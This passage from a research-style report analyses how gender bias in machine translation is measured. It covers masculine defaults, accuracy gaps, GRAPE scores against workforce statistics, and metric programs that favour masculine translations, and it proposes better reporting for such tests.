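The existing data allow a comparison between singular and plural nouns. In the 2024 test, 20 of the 28 sentence patterns have a slot for a noun, which is singular in 11 and plural in 9. A man who says *Soy un veterano* is referring to himself, so the masculine is specific. In "I like [...] veterans", it may be generic. If the gap is just as large in the singular patterns as in the plural ones, generic masculines can't be its main cause. If it appears only in the plural patterns, they probably are, though the patterns differ in other ways too.

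New test sentences could separate the meaning of the phrase from its grammatical form. The table shows five ways to start the sentence about Parisians.

| Spanish source | Who it refers to | Grammatical gender | Gender word needed in Basque |
|---|---|---|---|
| *los parisinos* | Everyone | Masculine | None |
| *la gente de París* ("the people of Paris") | Everyone | Feminine | None |
| *las parisinas* | Women | Feminine | *emakume* ("woman") |
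| *las mujeres parisinas* | Women | Feminine | *emakume* |
| *los hombres parisinos* | Men | Masculine | *gizon* ("man") |

*Los hombres parisinos* and *las mujeres parisinas* make a fair pair, because both state a gender and both need one extra word in Basque. Let Q(all), Q(men) and Q(women) be the scores on *los parisinos*, *los hombres parisinos* and *las mujeres parisinas*. Then:

Q(all) − Q(women) = [Q(all) − Q(men)] + [Q(men) − Q(women)]

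The first bracket is the drop in score from stating a gender, and the second is the gender gap. Suppose a system scores 60 on the general version, 56 on the one about men and 55 on the one about women. Comparing the general version with the one about women gives a difference of 5 points, but 4 of them come from stating a gender and only 1 from which gender is stated.

Comparing *las parisinas* with *las mujeres parisinas* would show whether systems lose gender when only a word ending marks it. If adding *mujeres* raises the score considerably, the system was probably leaving out that the people were women. The comparison works only if every Basque reference about women contains *emakume* or an equivalent.

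Frequency needs a separate test, since *los hombres parisinos* is itself much rarer than *los parisinos*. For each pair of sentences, let F(m) and F(f) be how often the masculine and feminine forms occur in a large collection of text, and let D be the difference between the two scores:

D = a + b × log₂(F(m) / F(f)) + error

Here b is the number of points the gap grows each time the ratio of masculine to feminine frequency doubles, and a is the gap when the two forms are equally common. The test would need nouns with common feminine forms, such as *enfermeras* ("female nurses") and *amas de casa*, but these are also stereotypically female roles, so a system that does better on them may be relying on the stereotype.

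Changing the training data would avoid that difficulty. Wang's team reshuffled names during training to test whether their rarity caused errors. Researchers could likewise take some training sentences about groups, put the Spanish in the feminine and add the word for women to the Basque. If the gap then shrinks for nouns that never appeared in the altered sentences, the cause is broader than the rarity of particular words.

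Neutral rewordings of the source are the easiest to try on a large scale, because suitable sentences already exist. mGeNTE, a dataset distributed by the Italian research centre FBK, is meant for testing translation from English, but researchers could translate its Spanish sentences back into English, using both the ordinary version with masculine forms and the gender-neutral one. Where the original English states no gender, it is a fair reference for both. If a system does better on the masculine wording than on the neutral one, the advantage can't come from treating men better than women, because neither version is about men in particular. However, the two wordings also differ in length and style, and a clumsy neutral phrase may be harder to translate for reasons unrelated to gender.

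## Whether a masculine default in the output counts as an error

The Italian for "I am a nurse" is *Sono un infermiere* if the speaker is a man and *Sono un'infermiera* if the speaker is a woman. When the English doesn't indicate the speaker's gender and a system writes the masculine, it may be using the general form, as Italian grammar allows, or it may be treating the speaker as a man. The words are the same either way, so a single translation can't show which it is, but published gender gaps depend on whether the test counts the masculine as an error.

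### Grammar or a guess

Murillo and colleagues found that every system they tested preferred masculine job titles when translating from Basque into Spanish and French. They attribute this partly to grammar, since the masculine is the unmarked form in both languages, and partly to its frequency in training data, but they still call it bias. Under the annotation rules in *ConGA*, annotators label every masculine form as masculine, even where a grammarian would call it generic. Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025), in *Assumed Identities*, take a middle position, arguing that a single translation of an ambiguous job title is neither biased nor unbiased, and that bias shows only in the pattern across many translations.

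The pattern of genders in a translation can be used to test the grammatical explanation. In one example, Google Translate was given an English sentence about six people walking into a bar, each identified only by job. Its Greek translation made the doctor, CEO and plumber masculine, and the nurse, secretary and cleaner feminine. A system that used the masculine as a general form would have made all six masculine. Google Translate evidently based the nurse's gender on the job, so it probably did the same for the plumber. The grammatical explanation is a better defence of a system that uses the masculine for everyone.

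A masculine default is easier to defend for groups than for individuals. One sentence in *ConGA* is about unnamed people who were "completely convinced" of someone's guilt. The Italian uses *convinti*, a masculine plural, which is the normal form for a mixed or unknown group. By contrast, most Italian readers will assume that a nurse who says *Sono un infermiere* ("I am a nurse") is a man.

In some languages, the masculine is correct even for a known woman, as with the Russian job titles mentioned earlier. In the tests by Staliūnaitė and colleagues, OPUS-MT, an older open translation model, sometimes combined a masculine noun with a feminine verb for a female courier. Russian allows this, but a program that checks only the noun would count it as an error. *FairTranslate* (2025) reports that a small language model, Gemma2-2B, translated masculine versions into French better than feminine ones,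 even for jobs associated with women, and suggests that the French convention of using masculine job titles may be the reason. That convention may explain the model's preference, but it doesn't justify it, because readers still get worse translations about women.

Even if no single translation is wrong, the default is worth measuring for a practical reason. The speaker usually has a gender, even if the source doesn't state it. If half the speakers are women and a system writes masculine forms 85% of the time, it will use the wrong gender for 85% of the women and 15% of the men. As with unfamiliar names, choosing at random would produce just as many mistakes but spread them evenly between women and men.

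### How a default distorts the accuracy gap

A masculine default also affects sentences that do state a person's gender, because a system that misses the cue falls back on it. The simple model used earlier for names, which is an illustration and comes from no paper, works for any gender cue. Let c be the share of cases in which the system follows the cue, and d the probability that it chooses the masculine in the rest. Then:

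Accuracy gap = (1 − c) × (2d − 1)

If c is 0.6 and d is 0.85, the system is right for 94% of the men (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.85) and 66% of the women (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.15), a gap of 28 points. If d falls to 0.75, the figures are 90% and 70%, and the gap is 20 points. The system follows no more cues than before, and its average accuracy is still 80%.

The gap would also fall to 20 points if d stayed at 0.85 and c rose from 0.6 to 0.71. Average accuracy would then rise to 86%, which would be a real improvement. The gap alone doesn't show whether c or d changed.

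### Pairs with "he" and "she", and sentences with "they"

Two measures come close to capturing c and d separately. The first is Minimal Pair Accuracy, the share of WinoMT pairs in which a system gets the person's gender right with both "he" and "she". For English-to-Italian translation, *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* reports 6.1% for OPUS-MT, 30.2% for NLLB and 38.5% for mBART, all older models.

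The second is Prior Bias, which *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* introduced in 2026. It replaces "he" or "she" with "they", as in "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair", and records how often the translation uses a masculine form for the person. No answer counts as right or wrong. Llama 2 used the masculine in 85.3% of cases, and TowerBase, which is Llama 2 with further training on multilingual text, did so in 85.6%. TowerInstruct, the instruction-tuned version of TowerBase, did so in 75.2%.

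These figures can test the model above if it accounts for the words whose gender WinoMT's program could not identify. The program counts these words, 9% to 13% of the total, as wrong. If u is their share, pair accuracy should be about (1 − u) × c, and the gap should be about (1 − u) × (1 − c) × (2d − 1).

| Model | Masculine with "they", % | Pairs right, % | Cue followed, % (estimate) | Gap expected, points | Gap measured, points |
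|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 85.3 | 13.1 | 14 | 55 | 57.5 |
| TowerBase | 85.6 | 12.3 | 14 | 55 | 55.8 |
| TowerInstruct | 75.2 | 36.7 | 42 | 25 | 20.9 |

The fit is good for the first two models and a little worse for the third. All three are small models from before 2025, so the figures are dated, but they show that a gap can shrink both because the default weakens and because the model uses cues better. By this calculation, the weaker default alone would have cut TowerBase's gap from 55 points to 39, and the better use of cues alone would have cut it to 37, so the two contributed about equally. Accuracy on men fell from 78.4% to 72.9% after instruction tuning, as a weaker default would cause.

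A system that ignores the pronoun can also get some pairs right by chance. If it picked the masculine at random 85% of the time, it would get both versions right in 0.85 × 0.15 = 13% of pairs, which is about what Llama 2 and TowerBase scored. But its ordinary accuracies on men and on women would add up to 100% once the unidentified words are set aside, while Llama 2's add up to 115%. The extra 15 points are a second estimate of c and agree with the 14% from the pairs, so Llama 2 does follow the pronoun, though not often.

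The values of c and d also vary by job. Of the pairs that Llama 2 got right, 73.4% were about jobs associated with women. A pronoun can change the gender used for a librarian, but the tendency to make a mechanic masculine was so strong that the feminine *la meccanica* never appeared. TowerInstruct's correct pairs were split almost equally between jobs associated with women and jobs associated with men.

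The repeated sampling that Staliūnaitė and colleagues used can show a default in a single sentence. When the source sentence called a mechanic "they", all 128 of OPUS-MT's Spanish translations were masculine. When it used "she", 43 were feminine. The team then applied a debiasing method that removes gender associations from job titles inside the model. In Ukrainian, this raised the number of feminine translations for "she" from 72 to all 128, but all the translations for "they" were also feminine. For this word, the method replaced a masculine default with a feminine one. A test with only "she" sentences would have shown just the improvement.

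### Labour statistics as a yardstick

If the source gives no gender, a test needs some standard for how many masculine forms are too many. One option is the gender balance of the actual workforce. Murillo and colleagues adapted WinoMT into WinoMTeus, a set of 1,827 Basque sentences in which nothing shows the gender of people in 78 occupations. They had the systems described earlier translate these into Spanish and French. Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the job titles (correctly in 95.5% of a checked sample), and the article or ending showed their gender. The team compared the results with July 2025 figures from Lanbide, the Basque public employment service.

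They first calculated how closely the share of feminine translations for each job followed the share of women in it. In Spanish, the correlation was highest for GPT-5 at 0.49, so the share of women accounts for about a quarter of the variation between jobs. It was 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.07 for the smaller Llama 3.1 model. But a correlation doesn't measure how often a system uses feminine forms overall. A system that rarely used them could still have a perfect correlation, even if it made 99% of plumbers and 90% of housekeepers masculine.

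The team therefore also used GRAPE, a measure from Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues:

GRAPE = observed share / expected share − 1

A score of 0 means a form appears as often as expected, 1 means twice as often, and −1 means never. Only 3.5% of Basque housekeepers are men, and the masculine score for housekeepers in Spanish, across all systems, was 23.4. The systems therefore made housekeepers masculine 24.4 times as often as expected, or in 85% of cases (3.5% × 24.4).

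The highest possible score is (1 / expected share) − 1, so it depends on the share of men in the job. The table shows both calculations for the five highest-scoring jobs among those with the most women.

| Occupation | Men in the workforce, % | GRAPE, masculine, Spanish | Masculine translations, % (implied) | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housekeeper | 3.5 | 23.4 | 85 | 27.6 |
| Tailor | 7.3 | 12.4 | 98 | 12.7 |
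| Receptionist | 10.7 | 7.7 | 93 | 8.3 |
| Cashier | 13.2 | 6.9 | 104 | 6.6 |
| Hairdresser | 13.8 | 5.9 | 95 | 6.2 |

The cashier's score is impossible, so either the score or the workforce figure must be wrong. Murillo and colleagues name housekeeper as the job most consistently overrepresented as masculine, but it has the lowest share of masculine translations of the five jobs. Its score is high because so few housekeepers are men. The order of the scores follows the order of the workforce figures. Measured in percentage points, the excess is 91 for tailors and 81 or 82 for housekeepers, receptionists and hairdressers.

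The same arithmetic makes women's overrepresentation look trivial. Nurse was the only job that several systems consistently made feminine, with a feminine score of 0.18 in Spanish, which the paper calls very weak compared with the masculine scores. But when 85% of the workers in a job are women, 0.18 is the highest feminine score possible, reached when a system makes every nurse a woman. A system that made every nurse a man would get a masculine score of 5.7.

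Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues also calculate GRAPE with an expected share of one half for each gender. The masculine score is then 2d − 1, the same factor as in the accuracy gap, and it ranges from −1 to 1 for every job. This version allows fair comparisons between occupations, although few real workplaces have the equal split it assumes as its standard.

The best guess is always the more common gender, which matches neither baseline. If 90% of hairdressers are women, a system that always writes the feminine is correct for 90% of them. A system that matches the workforce by choosing the feminine at random 90% of the time is correct for only 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. A GRAPE score of zero on labour statistics therefore shows that a system reproduces the workforce's gender split, not that it treats genders equally or guesses as accurately as possible.

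A third possible baseline is people's perception of which jobs are masculine or feminine. *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Farkas and Németh, 2020) compared Google Translate's English pronouns for Hungarian job titles with labour statistics and with a survey of Hungarians' perceptions. The translations were closer to the survey. That system is long out of date, but the result is a good reason not to treat a correlation with workforce statistics as evidence that a system has learned the actual make-up of the workforce. The system may instead have learned a stereotype that resembles it.

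### Separate counts for errors and guesses

WinoMTeus contains only people of unstated gender. *ConGA* covers people of both stated and unstated gender, using English sentences from TED talks and their Italian translations by TowerInstruct and mBART. An annotator labelled each person in the English as masculine, feminine or ambiguous, then the gendered forms in the Italian. A wrong form for a person of stated gender counts as an error, and a gendered form for a person of ambiguous gender counts as bias. Under the guidelines, however, each such translation of an ambiguous case is valid, and only an imbalance between masculine and feminine forms indicates bias.

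| English → Italian | TowerInstruct | mBART |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous → masculine | 215 | 221 |
| Ambiguous → feminine | 35 | 29 |
| Feminine → feminine | 104 | 88 |
| Feminine → masculine | 8 | 25 |
| Masculine → masculine | 173 | 165 |
| Masculine → feminine | 0 | 2 |

When TowerInstruct gave an ambiguous person a gender, it was masculine 86% of the time, compared with 88% for mBART. But TowerInstruct got the gender right for 93% of the women, and mBART for only 78%. The accuracy gap is 7 points for TowerInstruct and 21 for mBART. Since their defaults are nearly the same, most of that difference must come from how they use cues. One linguist did all the labelling, so agreement between labellers couldn't be measured, but a few disputed labels probably don't explain the difference between 8 errors and 25.

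The summary scores in the same paper again combine the two kinds of case. Masculine precision divides the 173 correct masculine forms by all 544 masculine forms in TowerInstruct's Italian, which gives 31.8%. Many of those 544 refer to people whose gender is ambiguous, and the guidelines don't class them as errors. Among people of stated gender, 173 of 181 masculine forms were right, or 96%. Someone who saw only the 31.8% would conclude that the system gets the gender of most men wrong.

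A translation can be clearly wrong even when the source leaves a person's gender ambiguous. In one sentence, a man tells someone, "you're still dry, you're just being nice." TowerInstruct used a feminine form for the listener in the first half (*asciutta*) and a masculine one in the second (*il bravo*). Either gender would have been fine if used throughout. *ConGA* classifies this example as bias, but it should count as an error whatever one thinks of the generic masculine.

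### When the scoring program prefers the masculine

Most of the quality estimation programs that Zaranis and colleagues tested made more mistakes on sentences about women, as described earlier. Most also scored the masculine translation higher than the feminine one when the source sentence didn't state the person's gender, which makes a system with a masculine default look better than it is. Among the COMETKiwi programs, this gap was wider in the larger ones. The differences are usually small. In the 2026 tests by Jang and colleagues, the feminine version received between 90% (COMETKiwi 23 XL in French) and 99.9% (MetricX 24 XL in Hindi) of the masculine version's score.

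Small differences in these scores matter when developers use them to choose training data or to pick the best of several translations. Zaranis and colleagues found that feminine translations fell below quality thresholds more often than equally valid masculine ones, and that picking translations by score made the output more biased.

Most programs scored neutral translations below gendered ones. This weakens a possible defense of the masculine default, that the generic masculine *infermiere* adds nothing when the English doesn't specify a gender, while *infermiera* does. On that reasoning, neutral wording should score at least as well as the masculine. Clumsy phrasing may account for some of the gap, but it can't explain why programs also score feminine forms higher for certain jobs.

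Those jobs come from *GAMBIT+* (Filandrianos, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of this kind. It has 8,771 short texts with job titles of unstated gender, translated from English, Finnish and Turkish into 11 languages, with a masculine and a feminine version of each translation. All 10 programs scored the two versions differently on average, but with so many texts, even a negligible difference would be statistically significant. The breakdown by occupation is more useful. Programs tended to favour the masculine version for jobs such as ships' engineer and plumber, and the feminine version for midwife and childcare worker.

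Averaging the published results for each program shows two different patterns. MetricX-25 favoured the masculine by 16% of its score range for the ten jobs with the strongest masculine tilt, and favoured the feminine by 12% for the ten with the weakest, which looks like a stereotype about jobs. Polycand-2 favoured the masculine by 14% in the first group and still favoured it by about 1% in the second, which looks more like a general preference for masculine forms combined with a stereotype. These percentages are only useful for comparing jobs within one program, because the method of calculating the range is unreliable. For one program, the average difference comes out at 104% of the range.

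The test sentences have faults too. A Claude model wrote the translations, and *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) points out that some of the Icelandic job titles don't exist. One is an invented feminine word for a writer. In another pair, both versions use the same made-up title for a nuclear plant operator, with "(fem.)" added to one, and a program should score that version lower. Icelandic had one of the largest score differences of the 11 languages, and faulty pairs may have inflated that difference. Filandrianos and colleagues had a second Claude model check a tenth of the data, but only for differences other than gender between the two versions.

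A program can also pick up a default from another system. Zaranis and colleagues tested whether programs could use a preceding sentence that reveals someone's gender. When they gave COMETKiwi 22 that sentence in English, it preferred the wrong gender in 28% of cases and made slightly fewer mistakes on women than on men. When they added a machine translation of the sentence, its error rate fell to 19%, but it made almost seven times as many mistakes on women as on men. They suspect that the translated context pushed the program towards the masculine. As with instruction tuning, the overall error rate doesn't show how the mistakes were split between women and men.

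### What a test should report

A test should first separate people whose gender is stated in the source from people whose gender is left open, and specify which group includes people identified only by name. For stated genders, the results should include accuracy on men and on women, the share of pairs with both versions right, and the share of words whose gender the program could not identify. When the source states that a person is a woman, a masculine form is an error unless it is established usage, as with some Russian job titles.

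For people whose gender is ambiguous, the test should report how many translations are masculine, how many are feminine and how many avoid gender. It should count individuals and groups separately, since the grammatical defence of a masculine default is much stronger for groups. It should also give the plain percentage for each occupation next to any comparison with the workforce. A translation that gives one person two genders should count as an error.

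Reported this way, TowerInstruct's results on the TED sentences would show 100% accuracy for men and 93% for women where the English states a gender. Where it doesn't, they would show that 86% of the gendered forms are masculine. People who consider the masculine a general form and people who consider it a guess would disagree about the third figure, but both could use the first two.
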